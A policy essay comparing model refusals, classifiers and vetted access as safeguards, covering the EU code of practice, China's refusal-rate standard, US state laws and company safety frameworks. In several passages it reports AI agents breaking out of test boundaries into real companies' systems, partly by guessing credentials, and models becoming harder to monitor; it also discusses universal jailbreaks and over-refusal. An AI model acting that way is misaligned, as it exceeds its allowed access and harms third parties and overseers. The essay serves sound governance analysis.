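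The political objection to access restrictions is that somebody has to decide who gets access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June 2026 by the British defence institute RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse excluded parties have. It predicts that countries that lose access to American models will turn to open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restriction concentrates power in a few Silicon Valley companies while governments and industry underfund computer security.

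Shevlane anticipated the charge and replied that companies needn't make the decisions alone, because a government can set the terms of access, as it does when it bans shops from selling alcohol to minors. Shevlane also argued that spreading a technology widely does not necessarily spread power. If everyone could get handcuffs, the police would still have the authority to make arrests. Similarly, employees can't use their company's surveillance software to monitor their boss.

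The handcuffs reply is sound, but it applies better to surveillance than to cybersecurity, where a small team with a strong model can protect itself against a larger attacker. The alcohol reply depends on governments publishing their terms. In June 2026 the US government took over deciding who could use Mythos and published no criteria, so state control does not guarantee an accountable process. RUSI lists several reasonable arguments for tiers and doesn't reject them as such. It objects that outsiders cannot see or contest how they work, which a well-written law could fix.

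Another objection is that determined adversaries will get similar capabilities anyway. *Asymmetry by Design* concedes that they could use open models just behind the frontier, steal an advanced model or build their own. The usual reply is that a delay is worth having. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* says that managing access can "buy defenders time to prepare". An access restriction is then a temporary measure whose value depends on how defenders use that time.

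### Regulating something other than the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, also start from the premise that harm depends on context. They draw a different conclusion from it. Their argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) goes like this:

1. Safety depends largely on "the context and the environment" in which people use a model.
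2. An adversary can use a model without revealing that context.
3. So a safeguard inside the model will miss some misuse and block a lot of innocent use.
4. Therefore "defenses against misuse must primarily be located outside models".

Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the page, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which companies have been improving for decades, work better.

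Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. A reviewer who can look at hundreds of an account's past requests has much more information than a classifier that must judge one request instantly. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have outsiders lead model testing, mainly to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

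Wybitul uses credentials to supply the missing context, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor move the defence to the place where the attack happens. Which is better depends on whether a good defence exists there, as it does for phishing. For engineered pathogens, the main candidate is the screening that companies do before making DNA to order. Carter and Butchello describe a study, involving Microsoft, of how well this screening works on sequences that AI tools have altered. The researchers decided that some of their own data and tools could help people get past the screening, so they protected this outside defence by restricting access to that material through tiers.

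Two of the essay's factual claims are also out of date. The essay argued that a chatbot gave would-be bioterrorists little beyond what was on the internet, because the hard part was the laboratory work. That was reasonable in 2024, but Wybitul cites a 2025 study in which leading models had more of the practical, tacit knowledge that laboratory work requires than 94% of expert virologists. The essay also rated open models' added risk in automated vulnerability detection as low. Narayanan and Kapoor's method of comparing a model with the tools people already have is still right, but it would give a very different answer for a model like Mythos.

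Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some measures make sense inside the model and others outside it, and that blanket statements against either don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions. They want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. In a footnote on sexual images of adults, they accept that a model can't determine whether there was consent, but they still consider it worthwhile for models to refuse all such requests. They don't think the same of refusing to write any emails.

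In that footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor in effect concede that the case for a blanket refusal depends on how many honest users it would hurt and how much harm it would prevent, rather than on the information available to the model. For the most dangerous BioTIER prompts, few people have a legitimate need for the answers and the possible harm is enormous, so by their own reasoning a regulator could insist on refusals there.

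Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for a "broad portfolio of defenses" in which alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, is "only one part". They want resilience, which they consider the most neglected part, to become central. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, access restrictions have the same weakness as refusals, because an attacker whom one company turns away can use another company's model.

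Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, draws a more radical conclusion from a similar premise. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never cause harm. The only way to be certain is to stop people from using the model directly, but that would give enormous power to the few who still could, and everyone else would have a strong motive to steal the model or train their own. Howard's slogan is "Regulate usage, not development". Under his proposal, the law would hold people liable for the harm they do with AI and require disclosure when anyone connects it to sensitive infrastructure. Governments would secure dangerous equipment, such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA. Developers could publish their weights, so that defenders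 everywhere could study and use the best models.

Howard's argument relies on the claim that a model can't cause harm until someone uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. This was more convincing before companies trained models to act on their own. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, they were taking a test that OpenAI had set. The test could count as a use, but rules for hospitals, banks and other customers would not have covered it.

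This gap is one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reject use-based rules as the main approach to regulating the most advanced AI. Dangerous traits such as a tendency to deceive may arise during training, and a customer can do little about them. Use-based rules can also apply very broadly. A 2025 Texas bill might have required a small business to write an impact assessment if it advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm would help decide who saw the advertisement.

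They are equally critical of laws that apply to particular models. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on them. A small version, o1‑mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but outperformed many leading models at coding. A law could instead cover models with dangerous properties, but then a developer could escape regulation by not looking for those properties.

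Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the developer as a company, an approach they call *entity-based regulation*. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a pill as a product because, once it has left the factory, it doesn't usually become more dangerous through anything its maker does. They supervise banks because a financial product can turn risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail. An AI service is more like the financial product because its safety depends on continuous monitoring, which is why they write that "There is no such thing as a safe model per se". A law of this kind could also cover risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as an employee who sabotages the monitoring or a company that fails to protect its research secrets.

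The proposal's weakness, for a regulator deciding whether to accept refusals, is that it doesn't specify what duties the law would impose. Ball and Ramakrishnan list options ranging from public disclosure, written risk plans and independent auditors to inspections like those at nuclear power plants. They don't choose among them and say they may disagree with each other about the details. A duty to write and follow a risk plan would be a management-based rule in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. Even if the law changed whom it covered, an official reading the developer's plan would still have to judge whether refusals were enough for a given capability.

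Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their own proposal. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts already have ways to disregard such arrangements, and there are so few leading developers that the trick would be obvious. The second is that a law covering only the biggest spenders will miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities spread to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They suggest massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which is close to what Kapoor and colleagues want. A binding regime in the US would also probably need a new statute. A month before the Fable order, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to require vetting of advanced models, and proposed voluntary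 testing instead.

### The facts that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom to give up for safety, but a large part is about facts.

The choice among these views depends partly on how long refusals and classifiers hold against skilled attackers, and on how dangerous the information that gets through is when they fail. Anthropic's case for general release would still hold after any number of minor jailbreaks, but not after a universal one that took little effort and stayed secret for months, at least where a single answer could do great harm. Even a classifier that nobody could trick couldn't tell a vaccine researcher from an impostor who asked the same question, so there would still be some case for vetting users.

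Another question is whether access restrictions hold, for how long, and whom they burden. Just Security noted reports in 2026 that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was limiting it to chosen organisations. Even a restriction that nobody breaches loses its value once an open-weight model can do the same things. RUSI judged in June that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed sharply, with closed models still ahead in the most difficult reasoning about exploits. A gap of a year would let defenders repair a great deal of software before attackers catch up. If the gap is only a few weeks, the restriction keeps out honest users for little benefit, and Kapoor and colleagues are right to put resilience first.

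The last question is whether a regulator can tell if a safeguard works. Developers know the most about their own models, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers have little reason to search hard for misuse they can't prevent. A company that built the strongest possible attack might have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous product. A regulator with the staff and access to run its own attacks could accept filters, because it would find out when they stopped working. A regulator without that ability might sensibly prefer a list of approved users, even one that stopped fewer attackers, because it could check the list. Entity-based regulation would work least well under a weak regulator, since its mildest forms consist of disclosures and plans that the developer writes.

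## What laws and official codes accept

Rules in the European Union, China and the United States already determine, at least by implication, whether a refusal counts as a safeguard. The EU's code of practice lists refusals and vetted access as equally acceptable examples of safeguards. China's standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. California's law requires developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but lets them choose the safeguards. None of the three ranks enforced access restrictions above refusals, even for the most dangerous capabilities. They differ much more in the proof they require.

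### Side by side in the EU's code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced ones on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't define mitigation, and it mentions neither refusals nor access restrictions.

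The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other developers must do so another way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

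That chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers safeguards against misuse in Measure 5.1. Mitigations must be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or attempts to retrain the model. The measure's eight examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users, withholding the weights at first, and filtering the training data.

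The list does not rank its items or require a developer to use more than one. A developer could rely on refusals alone if it could show that they were robust enough. That would be very hard for a dangerous open-weight model, because under Measure 5.1 the attacks include retraining and developers have to take their release strategy into account. The developer would have to remove the capability or withhold the weights. For a model on the developer's own servers, the measure does not settle whether refusals alone are enough.

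The code's definitions also leave open whether refusals are adequate safeguards. A mitigation is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art or something newer. "Best practice" means whatever the developers of these models accept as the best method at the time. If they all rely on refusals and classifiers, that shared practice supports the argument that these safeguards are adequate. However, the code expects developers to adopt at least the state of the art in many cases, and defines that as going beyond best practice.

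The code is far more specific about theft. A developer must protect its unreleased weights against at least a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. An appendix lists the controls: a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, multi-factor authentication, background checks on staff, and isolated environments to keep a model from copying itself to outside systems. A developer that skips one of them must achieve the same objective by other means. So the code requires enforced restrictions against theft but lets the developer decide how to stop a malicious customer. It also doesn't specify how skilled a customer the refusals must withstand. Testers must match the skills of the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios, so a developer whose scenarios assume less skilled attackers faces an easier test.

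### What a developer must show

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to offer the public a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, with refusals and a classifier as safeguards.

The company must already have a written framework that divides the risk into tiers defined by measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The framework also outlines the mitigations each tier would need. The company chooses the tiers and mitigations but must justify its choices.

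The company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, adding a *safety margin* under Measure 4.1. This margin is an allowance for error, unlike the band of blocked requests that Anthropic calls by the same name. It must cover the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that someone circumvents or disables the safeguards. If the company's testers got past the classifier once in 200 attempts, it can't assume that outsiders won't succeed more often after release.

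The code's margin requirement should favour safeguards that fail less often, because a safeguard with a record of being bypassed needs a wider margin. But the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so two companies with identical test results could choose very different margins and each write a plausible justification.

If the risk is still unacceptable after the margin is applied, Measure 4.2 forbids the company to proceed. The company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations, and repeat the assessment. This is the closest the code comes to ranking the safeguards. A developer may begin with refusals, but if they fall short, the remedies include limiting who gets the model.

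The most useful provision for judging refusals, in an appendix on testing, requires the company to test its mitigations as broadly and deeply as its reliance on them warrants. A developer that gives a model to a hundred vetted laboratories can test its refusals modestly, since vetting provides much of the protection. Our company relies on refusals and a classifier for all users, so it must try much harder to break them. It must consider whether they work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to weaken over time.

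This principle is sensible and would suit any regulator that accepts behavioural safeguards. But the code sets no minimum number of attacks, no required level of attacker skill beyond the developer's own scenarios, and no attack success rate at which a safeguard fails. The nearest thing to a figure is its advice that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

The company reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Under Measure 7.3, the report must describe every safety mitigation, explain how it meets Measure 5.1, and state its limitations. It must also compare the risk when the safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. If the gap is large, an official would see that the whole case depends on the safeguards. The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs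 from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks, so officials can check whether the company graded its tests fairly.

The report also lists the conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. For a company that relies on refusals, an obvious one is that somebody finds a universal jailbreak. The company would then have to update the report and reconsider whether the risk was still acceptable. But a company can disclose only the limitations it knows about, and it will know of fewer if it tests less rigorously.

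The code therefore also requires independent evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if it shows, with benchmark scores and a comparison of capabilities and safeguards, that its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case it must treat their absence as an extra source of uncertainty.

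Evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. They get adequate time and computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version shows how dangerous the model would be if every refusal failed. The developer picks the evaluators but must explain its choice to the AI Office.

Outside testing continues after release, which is a better check on refusals than a single test before launch because people keep inventing jailbreaks. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

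The AI Office doesn't have to approve any of this before the product goes on sale. The report is due by release, but the office can allow a company acting in good faith to deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it sends the main justification at once. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a management-based rule that includes a performance test, because the office can argue afterwards that the safeguards in the company's plan were not robust enough.

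### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its new powers to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require corrective measures. The Commission can also fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

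The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that not every developer received a request, because some had already been in close contact with the Commission.

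Since then, a different kind of failure has taken up much of the Commission's attention. During tests, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic had reported similar incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials. In these incidents, the boundary around the test, an enforced restriction on what an agent can reach, failed without any user talking the models out of a refusal.

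Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

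By early December the Commission was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Act may not cover these cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers a model that escapes from a test. The code helps the Commission because its signatories agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a promise under a voluntary code is weaker ground for a fine than the Act itself.

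These investigations test the Commission's willingness to use its powers, and they may produce the first official interpretation of what Article 55 requires. They probably won't settle how robust a refusal has to be, because that would take a case about customer misuse in which the office had attacked the safeguards itself or obtained a detailed report from someone who had.

The office has few people for such work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for the whole Act. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened a confidential whistleblower channel, which could be valuable because employees may know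 about weaknesses that a company's report omits.

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. They are right that relying on these declarations is the weak point. The code's questions about refusals are good, but for now the office depends heavily on the companies to answer them.

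### A ban on sexual deepfakes

The EU has taken a more direct approach by amending the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The ban is easy to apply to an app built to undress people in photographs, but harder to apply to a general image generator, which can produce such pictures only if its safeguards fail. If the ban applied regardless of the developer's precautions, a single successful jailbreak might put a general product in breach. If it exempted developers with effective preventive measures, refusals and filters would become a legal defence, and courts would have to decide how good they must be. It is unclear which reading the amended Act supports.

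The answer would not carry over neatly to weapons or hacking, where a blanket refusal would cost honest users far more.

### China's 95% rule

China has a numerical test in TC260-003, the basic security requirements for generative AI services that the national standards committee TC260 published in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over its approach from November 2025. The T marks the standard as recommended, but companies need a security assessment to register a public chatbot with the authorities, so in practice the standard is hard to ignore.

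Under the 2024 document, a provider writes two banks of questions to test when a model refuses. The first holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of 17 risks. Eight of the risks concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as material that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The second holds at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age and health.

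Testers draw at least 300 questions at random from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. In a separate test of ordinary output, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

The ceiling on wrong refusals is a good idea because a rule that measures only dangerous answers rewards over-refusal. Without the ceiling, a chatbot could pass by declining to discuss Chinese history at all. The EU's code has no such ceiling and only encourages developers to find precise methods that don't unduly reduce useful abilities, such as biomedical ones.

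The 95% figure is less informative than it looks. With 300 questions, a model can answer 15 that it should have refused and still pass. That result is consistent with a true refusal rate of about 92% to 97%. This range accounts for sampling error but not for the larger uncertainty about whether the questions resemble what a determined user would ask. The provider writes the questions, and the document sets no minimum number of jailbreaks. OpenAI's lower figure for its Astra model came from tests with jailbreaks, so Astra's refusals may well be stronger than those of a chatbot that passes the Chinese test.

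Repeated attempts also make refusals less reliable. If a model answers 5% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, a user has a better than even chance of getting at least one answer in 14 attempts, because 0.95^14 is about 0.49. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse the same question every time, but a user who learns from each refusal can succeed in fewer. One failure in 20 may be tolerable for an insulting joke, but not for instructions that could start an epidemic.

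The test can show that a provider has trained its model to refuse plainly worded requests on the listed subjects without refusing too much else. It costs little to run, and an official with access to the model can repeat it in a day or so, which makes it a reasonable way to catch a company that has done almost nothing. It was not designed for the capabilities at issue in the dispute over Fable. The 2024 document mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons as risks that deserve attention, but sets no separate threshold for them.

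The Chinese document also says a provider should suspend service to a user who enters illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in one day, and should keep minors away from services unsuitable for them. These access restrictions apply in addition to the refusal test, so neither can replace the other. None of them limits a dangerous capability to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. A provider may carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else, but at least three responsible people have to sign the report of a self-assessment.

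### US state laws enforce the company's own plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mentions neither refusals nor vetted access. Most of its duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply mitigations, and review whether the mitigations are adequate before deploying a model. The framework must also explain how they use third parties to assess the mitigations and how they secure unreleased weights.

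The law doesn't define "adequate". It requires the company to follow its own framework and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about the risks or how it manages them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that wrote that refusals were enough for a certain capability, tested them as it had promised, and reported the results honestly would comply, even if the refusals were weak. If it claimed that its refusals were robust while its own tests showed otherwise, it could be liable.

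California's SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, which is a rough test of uplift, but only if the source is not an AI model of the same general kind. Anthropic's comparison of Fable with other models would therefore not be enough. This condition prevents a race in which each company cites the others' weak safeguards, but it also means a company can't fully rely on the fact that its release adds nothing to what attackers already have.

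New York nearly adopted a stricter test. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have asked whether it was reasonable to rely on refusals for a given capability. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to publish frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

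Under a ban on unreasonable risk, companies would have learned what was acceptable mainly through lawsuits, perhaps after a disaster. But the ban would have given officials grounds to challenge a bad plan. Without it, officials can mostly check whether a company has a plan, describes it truthfully and follows it.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can compare a company's records with its framework to find out whether it ran the tests it promised. To find out whether those tests were any good, the auditor would also have to attack the safeguards or hire people who can.

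### The federal framework

President Trump's June 2, 2026 executive order on AI security set an August 1 deadline for a framework. It is uncertain whether the agencies finished it, and whether it tests safeguards or only capabilities.

A capability test measures what a model can do when it cooperates, such as whether it can write a working exploit for an unknown flaw. Officials can use it to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need protection. They can't use it to judge whether refusals provide that protection, because testers usually remove or bypass refusals to measure the underlying ability. Two companies with equally capable models could get the same result even if one had excellent safeguards and the other had almost none. To settle disputes like the one over Fable, a framework would have to include tests of the model as the public would receive it, with its safeguards running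 and skilled people trying to get past them.

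## What AI companies' own safety frameworks accept

California's law requires a developer to follow a framework that it wrote itself, so what the law requires depends largely on what the company chose to promise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, but only nine define the capabilities that trigger them. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would let a company offer a dangerous model to the public if the company itself judged the model's behavioural safeguards strong enough.

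### When safeguards become mandatory

For biological weapons, companies usually require safeguards once a model can help someone with modest training. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls its equivalent level "High" and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before a model at that level is released. At the "Critical" level, where a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, it requires safeguards even during development.

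Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking and large-scale manipulation. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, which carry proportionately lighter duties.

A company can apply safeguards before it is sure that a model has reached the capability level that requires them. In *ChatGPT agent*, the safety document for an agent that uses a browser and other tools, OpenAI explains that it treated the launch as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause biological harm. This is a sensible rule, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than missing ones.

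The frameworks differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous one, every release might add too little to reach the threshold. Meta's thresholds, as METR quotes them, depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this would let Meta release a dangerous model once a rival had released a similar one. Meta's framework is otherwise the strictest of the group, because Meta keeps a high-risk model inside the company until mitigations reduce the risk to moderate, and stops development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk.

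Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, although hacking was the reason for the company's most important restrictions in 2026. Anthropic covers hacking in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California law.

### Whether refusals are enough

Refusals alone would not satisfy Anthropic's policy. For the lower of its two weapons thresholds, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it first applied in May 2025. These include classifiers, testing by hired attackers, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and monitoring of the places where jailbreaks circulate. Nearly all of these protections support a behavioural safeguard. The set also includes access controls, but these loosen restrictions for vetted users by exempting them from the classifiers that apply to everyone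 else.

The policy also makes recommendations for the whole industry, which are more demanding than Anthropic's own promises. At the higher threshold, a model could stand in for the few experts who can develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs would be unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably. For its own models, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. ASL-3 was designed to stop much less capable attackers, so Anthropic could keep this promise and still fall short of its recommendation.

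OpenAI's framework gives three examples of claims a company might make about malicious users: that they can't get past the refusals, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Vetted access is therefore one possible argument among several. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because two officials could agree that a safeguard must "sufficiently minimize" a risk and still disagree about whether a particular classifier does.

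Google considers how well the mitigations work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can do, and how often similar harm has occurred. A narrow release can therefore make up for weaker refusals. Google can also accept weaker refusals if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because it reasons that its own release then probably adds little risk. The framework also allows Google to publish a dangerous model's weights if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks.

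Anthropic and OpenAI make similar allowances for competition. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In February 2026 it replaced this with commitments to delay its most advanced models in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead. Fortune (2025) reported that, under its revised 2025 framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

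Anthropic's justification is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be right, but if several companies reason this way, each can cite the others as a reason to proceed, and none has to withhold anything. Anthropic makes the argument somewhat harder to use by requiring both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report when the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

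Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, ordinarily decide whether the safeguards suffice. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. At Google, an internal governance body decides.

Outsiders have a limited role in Anthropic's framework. The company must obtain an external review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers publish their views but can't stop a release. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check on whether it followed its procedures. By design, this check does not cover whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic recommends a different system, in which third parties determine whether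 a developer's argument is adequate.

### A refusal rate or a judgement about attackers

xAI, which makes the Grok models, chose a number. Its risk management framework of August 2025 sets a condition for release: the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The limit is almost identical to the one in China's standard, though xAI applies it to misuse that could be far more destructive. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company describes its safeguards as appropriate for the model's capability threshold and gives refusal training as its example. It let outside evaluators test the refusal policy, but on an early snapshot rather than the finished model.

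With a fixed limit on the failure rate, a company can't argue that 8% is acceptable, but the limit treats all failures alike. Two models might each answer 4% of restricted queries. One fails at random and gives fragments of an answer. The other fails whenever a request contains a certain phrase, which appears in 4% of the test questions and works on any subject. Both would pass xAI's test, but anyone who discovered the phrase could get the second model to answer any restricted query.

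Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's standard at the time, which was robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this as a duty to identify the most likely routes to a weapon of mass destruction and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It rejected a numerical target, arguing that nobody could base one on real-world statistics because nobody had yet established how likely AI was to help someone build such a weapon.

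Anthropic expected that a non-expert would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months, so an occasional lapse in its safeguards would help very little. It saw the main danger as a universal jailbreak that preserved most of the model's ability, and therefore judged its classifiers largely by the effort needed to find one. In a public contest against an earlier version, the few people who got the model to answer every test question each needed at least an estimated 33 hours. Anthropic also offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It expected to repair many weaknesses within one to ten days, so an attacker who found one might not be able to use it for the months that developing a weapon would take.

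This is a better test than xAI's because it starts with how the harm would happen. Under it, the model with the secret phrase would count as a serious failure and the one with random lapses as a minor problem. But it has no pass mark. Anthropic did not specify whether 20 hours would have been enough, or whether 33 would be enough with better-funded contestants. Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and judged that it had passed, though it acknowledged that others could reasonably interpret the standard more strictly.

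The reasoning also depends on an attacker needing long and repeated help. Anthropic conceded that its protection was weaker where a little guidance would be enough. xAI's limit would not help against such a threat.

Anthropic's current policy comes a little closer to a measurable standard. The company promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the system it introduced to block dangerous questions about weapons. A regulator with access to both systems could test them against the same attackers. But attackers learn, so a classifier that was hard to beat in 2025 might be easy to beat now. The promise would be stronger if Anthropic tested both systems against the best current attacks and published how much effort it took to beat each one.

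### The restricted releases of 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all temporarily withheld strong models from the general public in 2026. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved partners in late June because the administration asked it to. OpenAI's framework would have allowed a general release, like that of GPT-5.5 in the spring, if the company judged the safeguards sufficient. The administration published no criteria for its request. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but the government had just forced a competitor's product offline.

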